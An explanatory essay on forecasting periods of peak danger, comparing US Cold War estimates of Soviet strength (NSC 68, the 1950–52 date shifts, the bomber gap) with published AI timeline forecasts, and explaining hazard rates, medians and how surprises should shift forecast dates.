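# Forecasting Windows of Peak Danger in AI Development, and How Surprises Distort Them

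## Danger windows, Cold War estimates and AI timelines

A danger-window forecast is a claim that the risk of some disaster will be higher during a specified period, the danger window, than before or after it. American officials repeatedly made such forecasts about the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and they moved the dates when events surprised them. Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now publish dates for when machines will match or outdo human experts, and they too have moved their dates, both later and earlier.

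In April 1950, NSC 68, the paper that set out American Cold War strategy, treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger. That November, during the Korean War, the US intelligence agencies warned that Soviet leaders might start a general war when their strength relative to the West was at its height. The agencies placed that period between late 1950 and the end of 1954, with the peak in about 1952, as Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Three decades later, some Western analysts expected what was called a "window of vulnerability" to stay open through much of the 1980s. *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1981) attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, the view that five to seven perilous years lay ahead.

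### Arrival, peak and gap

Warnings like these conflate claims that need separate evidence. An arrival claim gives the date by which somebody will have a capability. A peak-risk claim gives the time when disaster is most likely. A gap claim is that one rival has, or soon will have, more of something than the other.

NSC 68 shows how easily a forecast of when a capability will arrive can become a forecast of when danger will peak. The CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and NSC 68 treated that date as the moment of greatest danger. Yet CIA analysts had also judged that 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that judgment, and the CIA abandoned it two months later, Garthoff writes. The agencies agreed on the number of bombs but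 disagreed about whether having them would lead the Soviet Union to use them, and the danger date depended on the answer.

A gap depends on the forces of both countries. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s compared the planned American missile force with estimates of the future Soviet one, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a later CIA study of the episode. Such a gap can open or close because of a decision in Washington while nothing changes in Moscow. Knowing which country is ahead also isn't enough to judge the danger, because a country with the smaller force may still have enough to do terrible damage, and one with the larger force may have no wish to use it.

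### What the estimators could see

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) was the agreed judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question of importance to the president and his advisers, often with projections several years ahead. The form dates from 1950, when the CIA's new director, General Walter Bedell Smith, set up an Office of National Estimates after the agency's analysts had failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean war. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, headed the office from 1952 to 1967. The CIA historian Donald Steury describes its founding in his introduction to Kent's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). A board of senior officers, many of them academics, assembled each estimate from the agencies' contributions. A committee of agency heads reviewed the draft, but the Director of Central Intelligence alone was responsible for the result. Steury explains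 in the CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996) that an estimate was "national" because the agencies had agreed to it or had at least dissented knowingly. NIEs can still include alternative views in the text or in footnotes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes. The contributors had a stake in the estimates. For most of the 1950s the armed services supplied the military figures, and Kent found it hard to separate the Air Force's view of the Soviet bomber fleet from its wish for a large fleet of its own.

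They also had very little evidence. Stalin had closed most of the country to foreigners, and Soviet citizens who talked to Westerners risked the attention of the secret police. According to the CIA study, no Western agency could keep a spy with access to the Soviet missile programme for most of the 1950s. Émigrés could describe past work but knew little about current activity. Radar in Turkey tracked missile tests, and the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the main test centres but not most of the places where the Soviet military might have stationed missiles. Broad coverage came only with the Corona satellites. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Until then, analysts could prove that a missile base existed with one clear picture, but they could not rule out a large missile force without pictures of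 every plausible site. Soviet leaders made estimates harder still by boasting of weapons they did not have.

New weapons made mistakes more dangerous. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, it could not strike the United States directly, according to a 1950s Time cover story. It gained that ability with heavy bombers, which have the range to attack another continent. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to a later arms treaty, sets the usual threshold for a heavy bomber at 8,000 kilometres without refuelling. The same annex defines an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. "Ballistic" means the missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, after its engines have burned out.

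An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive, according to von Hippel (2024) in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, while bombers took hours. The first American radar network built to detect missile attacks gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to documents at the National Security Archive, and nobody at the time had a defence against a missile in flight. American planners therefore had to consider an attack that destroyed their bombers and missiles on the ground, so the number of Soviet weapons expected in a given year could look like a forecast of danger for that year.

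### What an AI timeline forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Two forecasters can name different years simply because they are forecasting different levels. The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts several levels. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A much higher one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the group saw a 50% chance that TED-AI would arrive by December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland saw a 50% chance by January 2035, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group has since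 published newer forecasts, including an update with its views as of April 2026.

These are claims about when such systems will arrive. Forecasting a danger window for AI also requires assumptions about what the systems would do, who would control them and how good the safeguards would be by then. Which company or country is ahead is a separate question.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland was predicting that TED-AI would arrive in a particular month. Each had a probability distribution, which means that he had spread his belief over many possible dates. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster does this for some milestone:

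| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% | 21% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 65% | 22% |
| Later or never | 35% | – | – |

The mode is the most likely date, here year 2. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here the middle of year 4. A forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully give either date.

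The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened already. For year 5, it is the 10% chance that the milestone arrives that year, divided by the 45% chance that it has not arrived before the year begins, which gives 22%. The rate for year 2 is the same, although the milestone is twice as likely to arrive in year 2 as in year 5. The hazard rate is the natural measure for a danger window, where the event is a disaster, because people who have reached year 5 unharmed want to know the risk they face from then on. If the table described a disaster, a reader who looked only at the second column would see a peak in year 2 and might call it the danger window, but the hazard rate barely changes from year 2 onwards.

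The table also shows that a forecast date can slip even when nothing surprising has happened. If year 1 passes without the milestone, which the forecaster had thought 90% likely, the forecaster removes that year's 10% and scales up the remaining probabilities. The median then moves back half a year, from the middle of year 4 to its end.

Journalists have confused these measures. The year 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario was a mode, while Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. The AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post later compared the old mode with his new median, which made the revision look about a year larger than it was. Several papers also used the figure that the group's model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations.

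Cold War estimates more often lack a number altogether. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent what odds he had meant. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, far higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%, he reported in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Measuring how far an estimate moved between two such documents therefore requires guessing the probability behind the wording of each.

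### Three kinds of surprise

A surprise is an observation to which a forecaster had given a low probability. How it should change a danger date depends on what it is about, and Kent's hypothetical of an officer describing photographs of a new airfield helps distinguish the cases. The length of the runway is a fact. Whether the airfield is military is knowable, but the officer can only judge it from the evidence. Whether the owners will extend the runway may be impossible to know, because they may not have decided.

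Some surprises are about what already exists. Analysts find an unexpected weapon, or more of one than they expected, as American observers thought they had at a Soviet air show in 1955. In Kent's terms, which weapons exist and how many there are is knowable, and better photographs can settle the question.

Other surprises concern how fast something is growing. Von Hippel writes that the first Soviet nuclear test, which the United States detected in 1949, came sooner than almost anyone had predicted. AI forecasters have mostly had surprises of this sort. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and others had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests of AI systems. It is harder to establish how fast something is growing than whether it exists, because that takes at least two observations and some assumption about whether the pace between them will last.

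Some surprises concern what an actor intends. In September 1962 Kent's office judged that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet practice. In October a U-2 photographed them there. American analysts already knew that the Soviet Union had such missiles, but they had misjudged Nikita Khrushchev's willingness to take the risk. Kent's defence, which Steury quotes in the 1994 collection, was that no estimating process can predict when an opponent is about to make a dramatically wrong decision. Steury was only partly persuaded, because he thought analysts could still have noticed and warned of the conditions that make erratic behaviour likely.

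An unexpected weapon changes the starting count, and unexpected speed changes the projection from it. A change in intentions can raise or lower the risk without moving any arrival date. Real events seldom make clear which of these has changed. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 was strong evidence about Soviet rockets but much weaker evidence about how many missiles Soviet leaders would choose to build. Intentions can also shift in response to the forecast. Garthoff observes that American estimators nearly always treated Soviet plans as given, even though those plans were partly a reaction to American policy, including policy based on the estimates.

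### The question

After a surprise, do forecasters overreact by moving the danger date further than the evidence warrants, or underreact by moving it too little? Are AI forecasters now repeating what Cold War estimators did?

To judge either, one first has to identify a revision, which is the change from one forecast to the next forecast of the same quantity. From 1946 to 1952, American agencies produced a series of worst-case estimates of Soviet ability to attack, usually for a date one and a half to two years ahead. Garthoff notes that the date receded as time passed, while the distance to it stayed the same. Each new estimate therefore moved the date, whether or not anyone had learned anything. A fixed-event forecast avoids this problem because it is a series of forecasts, made at different times, about one dated outcome, such as the number of Soviet heavy bombers in mid-1960.

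There is some reason to expect overreaction towards alarm. Intelligence officers thought that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only lead to excessive defences, and they leaned towards the worst plausible case. But in the same decade, as Garthoff also shows, they underestimated Soviet military spending, the number of Soviet soldiers and the medium-bomber force.

A wrong forecast doesn't prove that forecasters overreacted, because they can respond sensibly to misleading evidence and still miss by years. They can also overreact and turn out to be right. Their reactions should be judged by what they knew when they changed the date. For the Cold War, this means reading the declassified estimates in order, and for AI, it means using the reasons forecasters gave at the time.

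## How a danger window gets its dates

To date a danger window, a forecaster needs two curves. One is the threat, such as the growing number of atomic bombs a rival could use. The other is the largest attack a country's defences could withstand, which lags because money voted this year buys aircraft, radar stations and trained crews that enter service years later. The window opens when the threat exceeds what the defences can withstand and closes when the defences catch up. American estimators reasoned this way about the year 1961 in NIE 11-8-59, and some AI forecasts also have an opening and a closing date.

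Suppose a rival has 20 bombs and adds 20 a year, while its opponent can withstand an attack of up to 60. The opponent orders new defences today, which start to arrive in four years and then raise the number of bombs it can withstand by 40 a year. The window opens after two years, when the rival reaches 60 bombs. It closes after six years, when the rival has 140 bombs and the opponent can withstand that many.

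Now suppose a spy discovers that the rival already has 40 bombs. The window opens a year sooner and closes a year later, so it lasts six years instead of four. If, in the original case, the new defences began to arrive after three years instead of four, the window would still open after two years but would close after four instead of six. Rearmament changes the opening date only if some of the new defences arrive before the window opens.

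### From a window to a probability

The curves show when an attack would do intolerable damage. They don't show how likely anyone is to attack, so the forecaster has to choose a hazard rate for the years inside the window and another for the years outside it. Multiplying each rate by the number of years it lasts, and adding the results, gives the total hazard. Then:

chance of disaster = 1 − exp(−total hazard)

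The term exp(−total hazard) is the chance of getting through the whole period unharmed. It takes this form because a country has to get through each short stretch of the period in turn, and the chances of doing so multiply. Here are some illustrative cases, each covering ten years:

| Hazard rates | Total hazard | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three years at 6% a year, seven at 1% | 0.25 | 22% |
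| Six years at 6%, four at 1% | 0.40 | 33% |
| Three years at 6%, starting two years earlier, seven at 1% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Ten years at 2.5% | 0.25 | 22% |

Doubling the length of the window raises the ten-year chance from 22% to 33%. Moving the window two years earlier leaves the chance at 22%, as long as the whole window still falls within the ten years.

Moving the window from years 4–6 to years 2–4 raises the chance of disaster in the first three years from 3% to 12% and gives the country less time to prepare. "The danger will come sooner" and "the danger will last longer" are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

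### Two hundred bombs by 1954

The danger date in NSC 68 followed a surprise about how fast the Soviet threat was growing. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American aircraft collected proof of it in September. American scientific and military experts had predicted that the Soviets would not have a bomb before 1952 and would probably take longer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000). Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, preferred for a while to believe it was a laboratory accident. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, told him that Soviet technical capacity was much greater than "our most pessimistic experts had previously believed" and argued for a faster American build-up.

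The first bomb came about three years earlier than forecast, which was a good reason to move the whole threat curve three years earlier. It was much weaker evidence about how steeply the curve would rise, because one test explosion does not show how many bombs a country's factories can make in a year.

On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman approved work on a hydrogen bomb and ordered a review of American policy in light of Soviet atomic weapons. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the small group that wrote NSC 68 in about six weeks. The group used CIA figures for the Soviet stockpile, which the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission had all agreed to. It had no proper estimate of how accurately Soviet crews could deliver bombs, so it used a planning figure of 40–60%. The last column below applies that figure to the stockpile.

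| Date | Estimated Soviet bombs | Bombs on target at 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 | 10–27 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 | 80–120 |

These stockpile figures are from Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Excerpts from NSC-68* (1950) gives 40 instead of 45 for mid-1951, which doesn't affect the argument. The group believed that the Soviet Union already had more than enough aircraft to carry its bombs, so only the number of bombs limited the attack it could make. It judged that 100 bombs on American targets "would seriously damage this country". If half the bombs got through, hitting those targets would take 200, so the day the Soviet Union had 200 became "a critical date".

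The date was less certain than it looked, mainly because it depended on the stockpile estimate. Changing the delivery rate had a fairly small effect. At 60% the Soviet Union would need 167 bombs, and at 40% it would need 250. If its stockpile grew by 65 bombs a year, as in the estimated rise from 135 in mid-1953 to 200 in mid-1954, either change would move the date by less than a year. The stockpile estimate had a much larger effect, and it gave a range for every year except 1954, the year that set the date. By mid-1953 the low end of the range was growing by 25 bombs a year. At that pace the Soviet Union would not have had 200 bombs until 1958.

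The calculation also assumed that every bomb would be used against the United States. Yet NSC 68 stated that the same stockpile could devastate the British Isles and destroy the vital centres of Western Europe, according to an official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole, 1998).

Nitze's group needed a claim about Soviet leaders to infer a danger from a stockpile. NSC 68 said that American atomic forces were probably enough, for the moment, to deter a deliberate attack. But once Soviet leaders calculated that a surprise attack could cancel out American superiority, they "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". Two large opposing arsenals might then incite war. As the previous section described, CIA analysts had at first doubted that 200 bombs would have this effect.

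The forecast also depended on the Soviet Union achieving surprise and meeting no stronger defences than Washington had already planned. Under those plans, the window would open in 1954 and had no closing date. The group thought that without much more American military aid, Western Europe could not effectively oppose Soviet forces even by 1960. It recommended a rapid build-up so that the date would be "pushed into the future", a phrase quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. That recommendation makes the forecast hard to check afterwards, because if the United States rearmed and 1954 passed without a war, the build-up might have prevented one, or there might never have been one coming.

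Nitze wanted the paper to win larger defence budgets. His group privately thought the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security, when Truman's ceiling for the military was about $13 billion. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze said in 1953 that the group left the figure out because other officials would not have endorsed a paper that contained it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'".

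This is a reason to look harder at the steps that Nitze's group added, but it doesn't show that the date was wrong, since the stockpile figures came from the CIA and several agencies had accepted them. The Bureau of the Budget, which had persuaded Truman to adopt the spending ceiling, examined those steps at the time and denied that the Soviet Union was approaching military superiority. It pointed to American advantages in strategic aircraft, naval forces and nuclear weapons, and to the growing strength of the allies.

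Truman sent the paper back for costing in April instead of approving it, saying he would not "buy a pig in a poke". Even so, the date began to spread through the government. The National Security Resources Board, which planned for wartime mobilisation, drew up a civil defence programme on the expectation that an atomic attack would become possible by 1 July 1954. The programme's planned cost rose from $470 million in 1951 to $3.6 billion by 1954.

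### From 1954 to 1952

In August 1950, two months after North Korea invaded South Korea, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, moved the expected danger to an earlier date. According to Poole, the committee expected the Soviet Union's best period for starting a conflict to begin in 1951 and culminate in about 1953. It thought the Soviet Union would lose its lead in war production by the end of 1951 and its ability to conquer Western Europe by 1954. It also thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to delay their plans for world domination much. In effect, the committee predicted that Western rearmament would close the window and that Soviet leaders would act before then. None of the reasons Poole reports concerns the number of Soviet bombs.

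British intelligence officers heard these arguments at a conference in September and were not persuaded. They thought the Soviet Union would not risk a general war before 1955, because its economy was weak and its air forces and anti-aircraft defences were inadequate. That month General Hoyt Vandenberg, the US Air Force chief of staff, complained that the American build-up still had a target date of 1954, although intelligence officers now expected the most critical period in 1952. He wanted to move the target dates closer to 1952, but the Joint Chiefs turned him down.

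Then, in late November, 26 Chinese divisions struck the United Nations forces and drove them out of North Korea. "It looks like World War III is here," Truman wrote in his diary on 9 December, according to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*. By then the Joint Chiefs had adopted Vandenberg's idea. On 14 December Truman approved NSC 68/4, a revised plan that moved the target date for the build-up from mid-1954 to 30 June 1952 because "the period of greatest danger is directly before us".

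The plan called for 18 Army divisions, 397 major warships and 95 Air Force wings. The Joint Chiefs had proposed the same totals on 1 September, but for 1954. In November, when victory in Korea seemed close, they had cut their goals for mid-1952 to 16 divisions, 340 warships and 84 wings. China's entry into the war restored the September goals and moved their deadline up by two years.

Spending followed a different pattern. By the Wilson Center's figures, the defence budget rose from $13 billion in 1950 to $48 billion in 1951 and $60 billion in 1952, then fell to $47 billion in 1953. Officials had planned most of the first increase before the Chinese offensive. By early January 1951 Truman had signed appropriations of nearly $43 billion for the fiscal year. The largest addition, a request for $16.8 billion, went to Congress on 1 December but was based on a programme from earlier in November.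 North Korea's invasion had already ended the old spending ceiling, and China's entry mainly changed the schedule.

When the target date moved to 1952 in December 1950, the American reading of Soviet intentions had changed, but the estimate of the Soviet stockpile had not. NSC 68 had forecast that the Soviet Union would have 45–90 bombs in mid-1952 and could put at most 54 of them on target, about half of what Nitze's group had treated as critical. The stockpile estimate changed only in August 1951, when a review called NSC 114/1 concluded that the Soviet Union would probably have its 200 bombs by mid-1953, a year earlier than NSC 68 had forecast. Even the revised estimate pointed to 1953 rather than 1952.

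The evidence for the new reading was real but indirect. A National Intelligence Estimate of 3 December judged it highly improbable that China would have risked war with the United States without an explicit promise of Soviet support, but left open whether the Soviet Union meant to start a global war. If Soviet leaders had become readier to take risks, the hazard rate had risen immediately, regardless of the size of their stockpile. That was a good reason to hurry, but it didn't imply that the danger would peak in 1952.

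It helps to see what kind of date each year was. In NSC 68, 1954 was when the window would open. In NSC 68/4, mid-1952 was when the American forces should be ready, which makes it closer to a planned closing date. The November 1950 estimate described in the previous section did put the peak of danger in about 1952, but other forecasters at the time chose different years, as Poole's account shows:

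| When | Who | Period of danger | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1950 | NSC 68 | From 1954 | 200 Soviet bombs |
| August 1950 | US Joint Intelligence Committee | From 1951, culminating in about 1953 | Soviet advantages would fade |
| September 1950 | British intelligence | Not before 1955 | Weak Soviet economy and air defences |
| December 1950 | NSC 68/4 | Directly ahead | China's entry into the war |
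| Early 1951 | British Chiefs of Staff | Greatest at about the end of 1952 | Soviet relative strength at its height |
| Early 1951 | US Joint Chiefs | Already begun, lasting through 1954 | Deliberate war, or local Soviet action that spread |
| August 1951 | NSC 114/1 | Already begun, until the West was strong enough | Greater Soviet readiness to risk war |

The American and British forecasters had heard each other's arguments, but their dates still differed by years. The British date also moved from 1955 or later to the end of 1952 within about six months. Because the dates were so sensitive to judgments about Soviet leaders, they could not have come mainly from counting weapons.

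The build-up fell behind schedule. The Munitions Board estimated that at least 30% of the programmes in NSC 68/4 could not be finished by mid-1952. By August 1951 officials did not expect the Army to be ready for a global war until late 1953, or the Air Force to get its newest bombers until well into 1953. The Soviet stockpile was growing faster than forecast and American defences were arriving late, so the window was opening earlier and closing later, which on the two-curve model is worse than a simple change of date.

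Yet the sense of urgency faded. Poole calls NSC 114/1 the psychological high point of the rearmament effort. In October 1951 Truman approved further recommendations. A 1952 account of the resulting programme, published by the Office of the Historian, describes a production "plateau" through 1953 and 1954, at levels a healthy civilian economy could sustain. The planners acknowledged taking a calculated risk. Truman's government was already moving away from a crash programme before Dwight Eisenhower won the 1952 election.

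### Eisenhower and the "long haul"

Eisenhower rejected the idea of a crisis year in April 1953, when he approved NSC 149/2, which stopped tying the military programme to a specified date for readiness. Officials were to plan instead for a "floating" D-day, according to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Watson, 1998). Eisenhower told reporters on 30 April that he would not build up to maximum strength for "some specific date theoretically fixed for a specified time in the future". The approach became known as planning for the "long haul".

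Eisenhower explained his reasons in a broadcast on 19 May. He said Americans lived "not in an instant of danger but in an age of danger", so they needed defences they could afford indefinitely. He argued that rushed mobilisation wasted money and that technical change made fixed force goals unreliable, since three aircraft with modern weapons could now do nearly as much damage as the 2,700 that had supported the breakout from Normandy in 1944.

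*Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* (Eisenhower, 1953) is mostly about the economy. Eisenhower believed that Soviet leaders hoped to force the West into ruinous military spending, and that inflation or permanent government controls would damage the freedom the military was supposed to protect. Under the plans he had inherited, spending would peak in 1954 and 1955, just as scheduled tax cuts reduced revenue. Setting a danger year and building up forces to meet it had helped create a budget crisis at almost the same date.

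In March, Eisenhower's budget director, Joseph Dodge, had proposed cuts to balance the budget by 1955. The Army would have had to shrink from 20 divisions to 12 and the Air Force from 98 wings to 79. The Joint Chiefs had warned that such spending limits would pose "a grave threat to the survival of our allies" and to American security. The National Security Council gave up on the 1955 goal and settled on smaller cuts. The Air Force still lost the most, as its request for new spending authority fell from $16.8 billion to $11.7 billion and its goal for 1954 went from 133 wings to 114.

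Vandenberg and Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican, had publicly challenged the new president's policies in the weeks before a speech defending them, according to HISTORY.com's *Eisenhower rejects calls for U.S. isolationism* (2009). In a later reply, General Matthew Ridgway argued as he retired as Army chief of staff in 1955 that the free world had "ample resources" to face whatever form of aggression the Soviet bloc chose, and so did not need to concentrate on air power. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, called the message "not very important", Time reported.

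These critics had a stronger case about the size and make-up of the forces than about the crisis year. The Joint Chiefs could show what a given cut would do to their divisions and wings, but those effects were not evidence that any particular year was more dangerous than the next. Eisenhower had not shown that the risk was level, either. Watson traces the change to budget reviews, not to a new estimate of Soviet strength, and the stockpile that had worried Nitze was still growing. Giving up the crisis year also did not imply that the total danger was smaller. In the illustrative table, ten years at a steady 2.5% carry the same 22% chance of disaster as three years at 6% and seven at 1%. If the risk is steady, though, a force that peaks in one year and then decays is below its peak in all the other years, when the danger is just as great.

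## The bomber gap, 1954–1958

Eisenhower stopped planning for a crisis year in 1953, but the American intelligence agencies still had to estimate what Soviet forces could do on particular dates. The "bomber gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was getting ahead of the United States in heavy bombers. In 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 800 of them by mid-1960, and by the end of the decade they had cut the forecast to 135.

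The forecasts concerned two Soviet heavy bombers. The Bison had four jet engines and resembled the American B-52. The Bear had four turboprops, which are jet engines that drive propellers. The Soviet Union also had a medium bomber, the Badger, which could reach most American targets only on a one-way mission.

### From a flypast to a forecast

In 1954 the agencies expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of these estimates. Soviet designers had copied the American B-29 after the war, and analysts assumed they would keep following the American path, building first a giant propeller bomber like the B-36 and then a jet like the B-52, which would reach mass production by the end of the decade. But the Soviet air force had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the war, and had concentrated on fighters and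 smaller bombers during it.

The Bison first appeared in public at the 1954 May Day parade. At a display in 1955, about ten of them flew past the reviewing stand, then circled back in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. An air force always has some aircraft under repair, so analysts reasoned that 20 in the air could mean up to 40 in all. The ten were probably every Bison in existence. That July, three Bears appeared at an air show at Tushino, near Moscow, and they too seemed to be in regular production. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a different account of the trick, in which ten bombers of both types passed the stand six times in July.

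The repeated passes doubled the count, and the allowance for absent aircraft doubled it again. If analysts had treated the Bisons as one year's output and projected the same rate for five more years, 10 aircraft would have become 60 by mid-1960, and 40 would have become 240. The flypast could therefore explain a fourfold exaggeration, but the agencies were soon forecasting 500 Bisons for that date, so they must also have assumed that production would speed up.

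The agencies set out their reasons in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956). They believed that about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in service and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. To reach that total, the force would have to grow by nearly 15 aircraft a month for three and a half years. The agencies admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the force's planned size with confidence, so they reasoned largely from what they thought Soviet leaders needed. They expected those leaders to consider the ability to attack American nuclear forces mandatory. Because the Soviets would have to rely mainly on aircraft for such an attack, the agencies concluded that they would put substantial effort into long-range bombers.

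Some upward revision made sense, because the Bison, like the first Soviet atomic bomb, had arrived sooner than analysts expected. But the agencies had quadrupled their forecast of jet heavy bombers for mid-1959, and added 300 Bears, with very little evidence about how fast Soviet factories were building bombers.

### Nine bases without a Bison

The first U-2 flights let the intelligence agencies check their current count of Bison bombers. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, the aircraft photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them, according to *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The agencies believed there were about 27 such bases in the Soviet Union alone, so the Bisons could have been at one of the others.

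A made-up example shows roughly how much the empty bases should have counted. Suppose an air force has 27 bases and keeps its Bisons 20 to a base, and a spy plane photographs nine of the bases at random. If there are 40 Bisons, at two bases, the photographs will miss all of them 44% of the time. If there are 100, at five bases, they will miss all of them 11% of the time. Finding none should therefore cut the odds of 100 Bisons rather than 40 to about a quarter of what they were. The photographs were much weaker evidence of how many bombers the Soviet Union would build over the next four years than of how many it already had.

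In the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (January 1957), the agencies estimated that 40 Bisons and 35 Bears had been in service in October 1956, the same numbers they had given for January 1956. Yet they forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears for mid-1960, citing an increase in bomber regiments from 48 to 61 in nine months, the replacement of old piston-engined bombers, and Soviet work on in-flight refuelling. But by their own figures, all the growth in the bomber force over those months had come from Badgers, which had increased from 310 to 585.

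The Army's intelligence chief dissented. He noted that Soviet factories were making two or three Bisons a month, while the forecast required more than ten. He proposed a range of 180–500 Bisons and 240–300 Bears, with the low figures assuming that production continued at its current rate. In a separate footnote, the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Navy joined the Army in warning that Soviet leaders might put less effort into heavy bombers and that nobody could be confident of the forecast. Ten months earlier, a very similar warning had been in the text that all the agencies approved.

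The forecast survived because it rested on a belief about what Soviet leaders needed, which a low count of aircraft did not directly contradict. Analysts could treat each shortfall as a delay, but if they kept the total for 1960 the same, the remaining bombers had to arrive faster. By January 1957 the forecast required about 16 more heavy bombers a month, and by that summer about 20.

In May 1957 Sherman Kent's office compared the previous year's forecast with the latest evidence. The agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for mid-1957. The office now believed that 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears were in service, roughly a third of the projected total. It acknowledged in the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) that this "calls into question" the forecast of 800 bombers for 1960, but it advised against an interim correction.

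Kent's office had reasons to wait. It expected much better evidence on production within a few months, there were inconclusive signs that Bison output was at last rising, and it did not want to revise the bomber forecast separately from those for submarines and missiles. It proposed instead to start work on that part of the annual estimate about a month early. These were fair reasons to delay a new forecast for 1960, but weaker reasons to leave the current count uncorrected, because the office thought the agencies could probably already agree on fewer than 50 bombers of each type.

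### Counting at the factory

The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957) gave the new estimate in November. Analysts now had what they called "unusually good evidence" about the one factory known to make Bisons, which had built 65 by mid-1957. They had less evidence on Bears but thought about 50 existed. They estimated that about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears had reached operational units. Other reports suggested as many as 90 Bisons, but that would have required a second factory, and the analysts had almost no evidence of one.

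The agencies thought output was low either because Soviet engineers were waiting for better engines or, more probably, because Soviet planners had decided on a modest programme. Heavy bombers were expensive, war did not seem likely in the next few years, and the Badgers could attack the United States on one-way missions until better weapons were ready.

Despite this, the agencies forecast 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1960. Reaching even 400 would have required adding nearly nine aircraft a month for three years. The agencies' own counts had risen from 75 in October 1956 to about 90 in July 1957, or fewer than two a month, and at that pace the force would have reached about 150. A straight line is a crude forecast for a new weapon, because production often accelerates once a factory has solved its early problems. But the agencies had just concluded that the slow pace was probably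 deliberate, and even the low end of their forecast could be reached only if that pace ended soon.

The Air Force, which wanted a larger bomber fleet of its own, thought the forecast of 400–600 aircraft was too low. Its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders would consider a stronger intercontinental force essential while they worked on missiles. He expected all 400–600 aircraft to be bombers, with another 300–350 tankers, for a total of 700–950. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the true number would be nearer 400 than 600. They pointed out that earlier estimates had predicted large-scale production that never came, and that even the low figures required an increase in output that nobody had seen.

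The Navy's dissent was narrower. It expected the force to be near the bottom of the range, which was 150 aircraft in mid-1958, through that date. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a later White House memo, reports that the Navy favoured 400 for 1960–62, but the Navy's footnote did not include that estimate. The Army and the Joint Staff had argued from what the Soviet Union was producing, and their argument held up much better than the Air Force's, which was based on what the Soviet Union would need.

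### A decision not to build

By December 1958, a delay could not easily explain how few bombers the Soviet factories had built. The Moscow plant had finished only about a dozen Bisons since April, bringing the total to about 100. Analysts thought the Soviet Union had probably built no new Bears for well over a year, and no more than 50–60 altogether. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1958-1963* (1958) concluded that Soviet planners had "probably decided within the last year or two" against a rapid build-up with these models. The planners might have been disappointed with the aircraft, hopeful about newer bombers, or confident that they would soon have ICBMs.

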